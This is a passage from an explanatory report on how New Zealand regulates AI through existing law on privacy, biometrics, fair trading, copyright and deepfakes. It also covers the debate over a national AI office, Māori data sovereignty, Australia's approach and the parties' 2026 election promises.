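Assessing proportionality includes considering the cultural effects on Māori. A purely private benefit, such as a cheaper hiring process, has to outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree". An organisation that cannot yet show the processing is necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more. Organisations also have to tell people clearly, before or when they collect the information, why they are collecting it and whether there is an alternative.

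The limits on categorising people matter even more for the retailer. The Code generally bars organisations from using biometric information to infer personality, mood or emotion, with exceptions for purposes such as accessibility, serious safety threats and ethically approved research. None of the exceptions covers choosing call-centre staff, so the retailer is probably breaking the law if the tool infers from an applicant's face or voice that she is anxious or agreeable.

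If the tool reached the same conclusion from what she typed in a chat, the Code would not normally apply, because the content of an answer is not biometric information. Only the general privacy and discrimination rules would apply, even though the judgement about her and its effect on her chances would be the same. The Code also allows an organisation to estimate people's ages, but rejecting an applicant because of the result could still breach the Human Rights Act.

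The Code makes it harder to describe New Zealand's approach as technology-neutral, because it regulates a group of techniques that usually depend on AI, even though it is not an AI act. It also requires an assessment before anyone complains of harm. The Commissioner was able to make the Code under a general statute without waiting for a new one, so it is some of the best evidence for the government's view that existing law can adapt.

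### Fair trading and competition

The Commerce Commission published its own AI guidance on 18 November 2026. The guidance creates no new law. The Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that using AI does not shift "accountability and responsibility", as Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reported.

According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business may be responsible under the Fair Trading Act if its chatbot misleads customers about refunds, or if it publishes AI-written product claims without reasonable grounds. The Commission also warns against fake reviews, invented endorsements and "AI washing" (exaggerating what an AI product can do). A supplier that sold our retailer a hiring tool described as free of bias would need evidence for that claim.

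The Commission lists maximum penalties of NZ$600,000 for a business and NZ$200,000 for an individual, and each breach may carry its own penalty. In August 2026 the District Court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1.104 million for conduct that included staff posting positive reviews without disclosing where they worked. The case did not involve AI, but the same law would apply if a company used a chatbot to write such reviews.

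Under the Commerce Act 1986, the main danger is shared pricing software. If a retailer and its competitors use the same service, and it bases its recommendations on their confidential data, they could end up in a cartel without meeting. The Commerce Commission advises businesses to ask a supplier what data the software uses and whether it keeps each client's data separate. A company can face a penalty of NZ$10 million, three times its gain or 10% of turnover, whichever is greatest. Individuals can go to prison for up to seven years for cartel conduct.

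These penalties are serious, but they come after the event. The Commerce Commission's *Q and As AI webinar* contrasts the Commission's two Acts, which deal with conduct that has already occurred, with newer AI laws that set rules in advance to prevent harm. The Commission's approach works best when customers can see that something has gone wrong, such as when a shop refuses to pay a refund its chatbot promised. Job applicants often have no comparable sign that something has gone wrong.

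### Public agencies, hospitals and courts

If a government department used the retailer's tool, it would have to follow the same privacy and discrimination law. Under the Official Information Act 1982, people could also ask the department for written reasons for a decision about them and for the internal rules it used, subject to some exceptions. Private-sector applicants lack these rights. A department that could not explain its tool's decisions might struggle to comply with the Act.

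The two documents written specifically for government are weaker. Agencies can choose whether to sign the 2020 Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand. Those that sign promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, keep human oversight and give people a way to challenge the results. The Public Service AI Framework, which the Government Chief Digital Officer released in early 2025, is guidance that sets out principles for using AI responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) had already classed New Zealand's AI-specific rules as non-binding, and the Framework did not change that. MBIE could therefore drop its internal AI policy in March 2026 and still be subject to all the binding law described above.

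The Law Commission planned to start a review of automated decision-making in the public sector in 2026, according to Massey and colleagues. The Commission could recommend firmer rules for government agencies, but the review would not cover private businesses such as our retailer.

Health New Zealand, the public health service, has a National AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group that assesses proposals to use AI and advises on their risks. The group's advice is an internal check and is not legislation. Patients' legal protection comes mainly from the binding Health Information Privacy Code 2020.

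In 2023, the courts issued guidelines on generative AI for judges, lawyers and people without a lawyer. Court users generally do not have to disclose AI use unless the court asks, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. They are responsible for what they file. In a 2026 case, *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei*, the Supreme Court warned that relying on citations invented by AI may amount to obstruction of justice or contempt of court. An applicant who used a chatbot to prepare a discrimination claim would need to check every case the chatbot cited.

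### Copyright and AI training

The Copyright Act 1994, another law that MBIE administers, has no provision on AI training. Training usually involves copying many works, and copying a substantial part of a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The Act has exceptions for purposes such as research, private study and news reporting, but none for text and data mining, the large-scale copying that developers use to build training sets. A company that trained a commercial model in New Zealand on unlicensed novels would be taking a considerable legal risk.

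Most large models come from overseas, and New Zealand's Copyright Act offers little help against copying done in another country. New Zealand authors may also be unable to tell whether a developer used their work, because the Act does not require developers to disclose training data. Changing the Act could settle the legal position of local developers and might require companies that sell in New Zealand to be more open, but it could not by itself control training abroad.

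MBIE has done little about this so far beyond promising in the strategy to monitor developments abroad.

AI and copyright came up in Parliament anyway in August 2026, when a select committee heard submissions on a bill to allow the use of copyright works for parody and satire. Creative industry groups objected partly because the bill did not address AI, and they feared it would make it easier for AI companies to exploit their work. In *Maximalist copyright bullcrap*, a post on his political blog, Farrar (2026) called this a red herring because the exception would cover only parody and satire. He is probably right that the bill would not legalise AI training in general, but that does not answer the groups' other complaint, that Parliament was amending copyright law without dealing with what they saw as the main source of infringement.

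### Deepfakes and the case for amending existing law

Ministers argue that when existing law falls short, Parliament can amend it without passing an AI act. Sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people, are a good test of this argument. Prosecutors can already charge someone with causing harm by posting a digital communication, but they have to prove that the person intended harm. Posting an intimate recording without consent is a separate offence, but it is unclear how far this covers AI-generated images.

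The Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill, from the ACT MP Laura McClure, would close that gap. Under its wider definition, an "intimate visual recording" could also be an image that someone made or changed to look like a real person who had not agreed to it. According to the bill's explanatory note, existing offences in the Crimes Act 1961 and the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 would then apply to these images. In a statement from ACT, McClure called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" and said she was not trying to create a new regulatory regime.

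The government's argument is most convincing here. The harm is specific, the offences already exist, and every party supported the deepfake bill at its first reading on 20 May 2026. But the process was slow and depended partly on luck. It was a member's bill, not a government one, and it reached Parliament only because officials drew it from a ballot in October 2025 (Dexter, *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*, RNZ).

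The bill had not become law by the election. New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) lists the select committee's report as due on 19 November 2026, twelve days after the election. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves unless the new House reinstates them, so this one may not proceed despite unanimous support in May.

A new definition would also do little to regulate the companies that make the tools. In its *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026), Mana Mokopuna, the Children's Commission, supported the bill but asked for an online safety regulator and a ban on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. It also wanted the age of consent in the bill raised from 16 to 18. These proposals go beyond amending an offence, and a regulator would need new powers and money.

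The bill would cover political deepfakes only if they were sexual. In the 2023 election campaign, the National Party used AI-generated pictures of people in advertisements attacking its opponents, including one of robbers in a jewellery shop. The Electoral Commission applied the ordinary advertising rules, which require an election advertisement to identify its promoter but not to disclose that AI made the picture.

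## Is the light-touch approach enough?

### Does voluntary guidance protect people?

The day the strategy came out, Andrew Lensen, the Victoria University of Wellington researcher who later obtained MBIE's drafts, called it "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues in *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, Science Media Centre's collection of expert reactions. Lensen argued that principles do little to reduce harm or bias without legislation and a well-funded body to enforce it. He asked why MBIE gave no guidance on checking whether a healthcare AI system designed in the United States suits New Zealand's population. Health New Zealand's expert group assesses AI proposals for the public health service but can only advise.

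Other academics were divided. Collin Bjork of Massey University called the announcement "a nothing burger" because it contained few new policies and relied on laws that were partly out of date. Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury thought the focus on adopting generative AI was sensible, but wanted more detail on ethics and on AI replacing workers.

Richard Wagstaff, then president of the Council of Trade Unions, told RNZ that clerical and administrative staff were at high risk of losing their jobs, and that AI surveillance could harm workers' health and safety. Employment law and the biometrics code address some of these concerns, but neither funds retraining, which Wagstaff also wanted.

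On 1 September 2025, more than 20 experts wrote to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and Labour leader Chris Hipkins to ask for binding regulation and a national oversight body, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. Lensen wrote the letter with Chris McGavin, who runs an AI consultancy with him, and Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury. More than 800 members of the public later signed it, including the Greens' co-leaders, according to The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI*.

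The letter calls for stricter rules for riskier uses. In Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, McGavin explains that a spell checker would face few requirements compared with a facial recognition tool. He would accept either an AI act or changes to existing law. Alistair Knott, a professor of AI who signed the letter, does not want a New Zealand act on how multinationals develop AI because he thinks international coalitions are better placed to oversee that. Ministers have argued mainly against a single broad act, so they have not answered much of what these critics propose.

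Penny Simmonds, the minister and National's technology spokesperson, defended the strategy to RNZ in October 2026 as "proportionate to the risks that are there", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). She wanted New Zealand to be "fast followers of good practice" and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios".

New Zealand has a reasonable case for following other countries, since it has little influence over how American companies build their models and can learn from others' mistakes. But the critics are mostly talking about harm that has already happened. Mudgway mentions apps that produce fake nude images, and internal documents in which Meta permitted its chatbots to flirt with children. In the second case, she asks whether the perpetrator is the child who typed the prompt or the platform, and says it is unclear whether any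 New Zealand law holds the platform responsible.

A fast follower also has to be fast, and even the uncontroversial deepfake bill had not become law by the election.

### What would an AI office do?

In September 2026, after the heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow AI development, several New Zealand academics renewed their call for a national AI office or institute. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Lensen said he would love to see a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He wanted a New Zealand institute with a mandate to "oversee and govern" domestic AI use. Mudgway was wary of focusing on the most advanced models when people were already using existing ones to make sexual deepfakes (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*).

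Lensen's institute sounds like a regulator. Knott has described a more modest body that would coordinate policy and represent New Zealand in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. In 2025 he cited the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search engines negotiate with New Zealand publishers over the use of their news. Google had since started putting AI summaries above its search results, which draw on news stories and give people less reason to click on them, so the bill now had a lot to do with AI. Knott thought that neither side of Parliament had properly noticed this, and that an oversight body would have. Such a body would not need an AI act to do this.

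It might not need much money either. In the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?* (July 2026), Knott pointed out that the government was already assembling many of the parts. It had moved digital services into one agency, and MBIE was setting up an advanced technology institute with a national centre of AI expertise. Knott declared that he belonged to a group applying for MBIE's AI funding.

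Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law specialist at the University of Auckland, suggested in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026) that an AI office could be set up before there are AI rules and help write them. As a precedent, he cited the office of Privacy Commissioner, which Parliament created in 1991, two years before the main privacy rules came into force.

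National would rather spread the work across departments. This uses existing expertise, since the Commerce Commission already knows how to deal with misleading advertising and the Privacy Commissioner with careless handling of data. But nobody is clearly responsible for finding the gaps between them, a task close to what the Privacy Commissioner asked for in both 2024 and 2025. Even David Seymour, the ACT leader and a sceptic about new regulators, said in October that "somebody in government" should monitor developments overseas so that New Zealand can follow quickly.

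An office that only coordinates would not give job applicants a right to know that a tool had scored them, because that right would require a change in the law.

### Does light regulation give businesses certainty?

Business groups mostly liked the strategy. Simon Bridges, who runs the Auckland Business Chamber, said in its *New AI Strategy A Confidence Boost For Kiwi Business* that the strategy "clears up uncertainty", and RNZ's *Government launches new AI strategy* (2025) reported praise from Business NZ. These groups reason that firms invest more when they expect stable rules. MBIE makes the same argument in the strategy, but supports it with a report written for the US Congress instead of evidence from New Zealand.

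The critics also want legal certainty. McGavin thinks the lack of clear regulation has probably stifled more innovation than it has encouraged. Olivia Erdelyi, a law lecturer who signed the open letter, argues that legal uncertainty is already holding back AI adoption.

The two sides partly mean different things by uncertainty. The strategy reassures firms that the government does not plan an AI act, but it does less to explain how current law applies to a particular product. It also cannot bind the next government, and Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, said before the election that his party's plan would "supersede the strategy". Legislation supported by both main parties would probably last longer, which is one reason the letter went to both leaders.

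The great majority of larger organisations in Datacom's 2026 survey already used AI, so the absence of an AI act has not prevented widespread adoption. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms are waiting for regulation, although uncertainty may still discourage smaller firms or keep large ones from riskier uses.

Some in the technology sector thought the strategy was weak even as a plan for adoption. Griffin, in *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out*, compared it with the approach of Australia, which set up a National AI Centre to drive uptake. He wanted a funded push with clear targets and milestones.

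The AI Forum, the industry body, is hard to treat as an independent judge because it collaborated with MBIE on the earlier attempt at a strategy and commented on this one. The MBIE draft from May 2025 opened with the Forum's vision for 2030 and credited its *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa New Zealand* with helping to prepare the way. The published version omits the Blueprint but praises the Forum's growth to more than 230 member organisations and its annual summit.

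AI Forum NZ also asks more of firms than a light-touch approach might suggest, though its guidance is also voluntary. Its website, *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand*, turns MBIE's business guidance into practical steps, from basic policies and records of AI use to advanced checks for bias. The Forum argues that good governance saves money by avoiding rework, and that responsible AI begins with strong data governance and honouring the principles of Te Tiriti.

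### Te Tiriti and Māori data sovereignty

Privacy law mainly protects individuals. Māori data sovereignty adds that a community can have rights over data too. Suppose a company wants to train a speech model on old recordings of elders from an iwi (tribe). The Privacy Act might protect a living person mentioned in the recordings, but it does not give the iwi control over their language and stories. Under Māori data sovereignty, the iwi would have a say in whether the company could use the recordings, on what terms and for whose benefit.

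Supporters base this on Te Tiriti, whose Māori text guarantees tino rangatiratanga (authority or self-determination) over taonga (treasured things). Sophie Bradwell-Pollack, an adviser at the Human Rights Commission, said in 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026) that Māori data includes language and culture as well as basic facts about a person.

MBIE accepts part of this argument in the strategy's case study on cultural intellectual property, which says that Māori see their knowledge and data as taonga and that training AI on cultural knowledge without consent could lead to misappropriation and "loss of data sovereignty". The case study offers little in response. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, is "exploring ways" to support appropriate use and prevent commercial misappropriation, and the government's Centre for Data Ethics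 and Innovation has published guidance on using Māori data. The May draft scheduled a policy on cultural intellectual property in AI for 2026 at the latest, but the final text has no deadline. It also gives iwi no power to refuse a developer the use of their knowledge or data.

Lensen objected that MBIE had left Te Tiriti out of the strategy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on AI governance, was more positive in the same collection of reactions. He said the strategy's tens of references to Māori, Māori data and culture gave "a fair and representative consideration of Māori", and that other legal protections apply whether or not a strategy mentions them. Taiuru chaired the AI Forum's Māori advisory panel, which had commented on the strategy for MBIE.

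Taiuru is right that leaving out Te Tiriti does not cancel the Crown's obligations. But the data-related statutes that Taiuru lists as referring to Te Tiriti cover particular fields, such as official statistics, health and education. The company with the old recordings could fall outside all of them. In that case iwi lack the power to say no, and adding a paragraph about Te Tiriti to the strategy would not have given it to them.

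Māori organisations have started to write their own rules for AI. Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for iwi, has published safeguards. Its chair, Rāhui Papa, said in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* that ethical AI meant honouring Te Tiriti, giving Māori a leading role in governance and "holding agencies accountable". Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist who signed the open letter, also wants Māori involved as a Tiriti partner. He worries about deepfakes of Māori leaders and about algorithms whose designers do not understand how tribes make decisions.

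In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission published a report calling for Te Tiriti and Māori data sovereignty to be central to AI governance. Bradwell-Pollack acknowledged that New Zealand may not be able to control how foreign companies build AI, but said it can decide how people use it within the country. She wanted the government to be open about any AI it uses to make decisions about people, and to give them a remedy when something goes wrong. Paul Goldsmith's office replied that he would consider the recommendations and that the government would table a response in Parliament. Goldsmith is leaving office, so someone else may handle the response.

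### Would regulation raise trust?

Both AI use and concern about AI are common in New Zealand. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues (2026), in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, cite InternetNZ's 2026 survey, in which nearly eight in ten people had used AI tools in the past year and more than half used them at least weekly. They report that unease is rising along with use. The surveys that Collins and Reti took to Cabinet also pointed to widespread concern about AI.

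Both sides cite this unease to support their position. Ministers treat mistrust as an obstacle to adoption and hope to reduce it through guidance and a public show of support. The open letter says regulation would increase trust, and Lensen adds that it would give businesses confidence.

None of these figures shows that either remedy works. People who say they are concerned about a lack of regulation presumably want more of it, but a new law might not make them trust a chatbot or use it more often. The Verian figure that Collins cited also combines lack of regulation with misuse and unintended harm, so it does not measure support for an AI act. Testing whether a law increases trust or use would require something like surveys before and after a country changed its law, with a similar country for comparison.

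The InternetNZ figures suggest that trust matters less for adoption than both sides assume, because many people use AI despite their worries. Some may have little choice, for example when a search engine adds AI summaries or an employer brings in new software.

It is also unclear whether higher trust is a good aim. Lensen told Tribe that he sees New Zealanders' distrust as "a good thing" because it could make them careful adopters. On this view, regulation should make AI products more trustworthy, and it could succeed even if the public stayed wary.

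### Australia's changes of course

Australia's policy, which critics often hold up as an example, has been inconsistent. In 2024 the Australian government planned to regulate high-risk AI, and McGavin still recommended its proposed "mandatory guardrails" as a model in September 2025. The government later abandoned the plan, according to Lisa Given of RMIT University in Melbourne. It also proposed and then paused a digital duty of care, which would hold technology companies responsible for harmful content and design.

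On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new national standards and an Office of AI within his own department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). According to Scimex, he also promised a single national framework and ruled out a copyright waiver for AI companies. New rules would govern where companies can build large data centres and how much power and water they can use. The government said it would bring back the duty of care legislation that year. Given called the office a significant shift towards a "more hands-on and proactive" approach.

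Other Australian experts were less impressed. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the announcement "too little, too late" and thought the government was still mainly trying to attract investment. Joel Pearson of the University of New South Wales pointed out that data centres would have to supply more power than they used, while employers would not have to warn or retrain workers before automating their jobs.

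Australia's example shows that a similar country can decide that relying on separate departments is inadequate. But it is not a precedent for a general AI act, because Australia set up its office after dropping its plan to regulate high-risk AI. Lensen told The Spinoff that New Zealand's trading partners "all have some version of AI regulations", which is true of Australia only if "regulations" includes privacy law, standards and rules for data centres.

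Alignment would have a practical benefit for New Zealand because many firms work in both countries. Lensen suggested that New Zealand could "copy their homework" while adding its own obligations under Te Tiriti. This would also be fast following, but someone would be responsible for doing it.

### What did the parties promise in 2026?

In July 2026 Lensen complained that no major party had a standalone AI policy for the election. By late October several did, and they differed most clearly over whether to create an office.

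| Party | Central AI office | Other main proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| National | No | Keep the strategy and spread the work across departments |
| Labour | Yes, in the prime minister's department | An online safety regulator with a wider mandate, a copyright framework and human accountability for decisions |
| Greens | Yes, later becoming an independent AI Commission | Rights to challenge or opt out of AI-assisted decisions, audits of high-risk algorithms and labels on AI content |
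| ACT | No, but somebody to monitor developments overseas | Laura McClure's deepfake bill |

The New Zealand Labour Party launched its plan on 9 September and argued in *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) that National's approach "leaves too many decisions to the Big Tech companies". Labour's plan differs less from that approach than this criticism suggests. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that Labour would look for gaps in existing law and fill them where needed. National describes its policy the same way. Labour would also extend the AI Advisory Pilot for small businesses.

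The larger differences are that Labour would make a senior minister responsible for AI, publish a work programme across government, and align standards with Australia. It also promised to work with iwi and hapū (subtribes) on how organisations collect, own, govern and use Māori data. Labour said the office would use existing resources, but Davidson could not say how much the whole plan would cost. The Council of Trade Unions welcomed the plan in *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy* (2026), where its new president, Sandra Grey, accused National of copying "Silicon Valley hype" and failing to protect workers.

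Seymour was unconvinced by Labour's online safety regulator because he thought the Department of Internal Affairs already did that job. National had also proposed such a regulator as part of its plan to ban under-16s from social media, so its disagreement with Labour was largely about how broad the regulator's powers should be.

The Greens' plan of 12 October went furthest. According to News Wire, it would ban fully automated decisions in public services that could substantively affect someone's life, and would create public registers of the AI systems that agencies use. The party also promised to encourage research into language models built in New Zealand, to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. This challenges the strategy's central choice to adopt models from elsewhere, though the Greens did not promise to fund a competitor to ChatGPT.

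The parties agreed more on data centres. National, Labour and the Greens all wanted new ones to bring their own electricity supply, although only the Greens called for a one-year pause on new consents, which Hipkins opposed. New Zealand First did not respond when The Spinoff asked about its AI policy in August.

A month after the 7 November election, coalition talks were still under way, the July 2025 strategy remained in place, and New Zealand still had no AI office.
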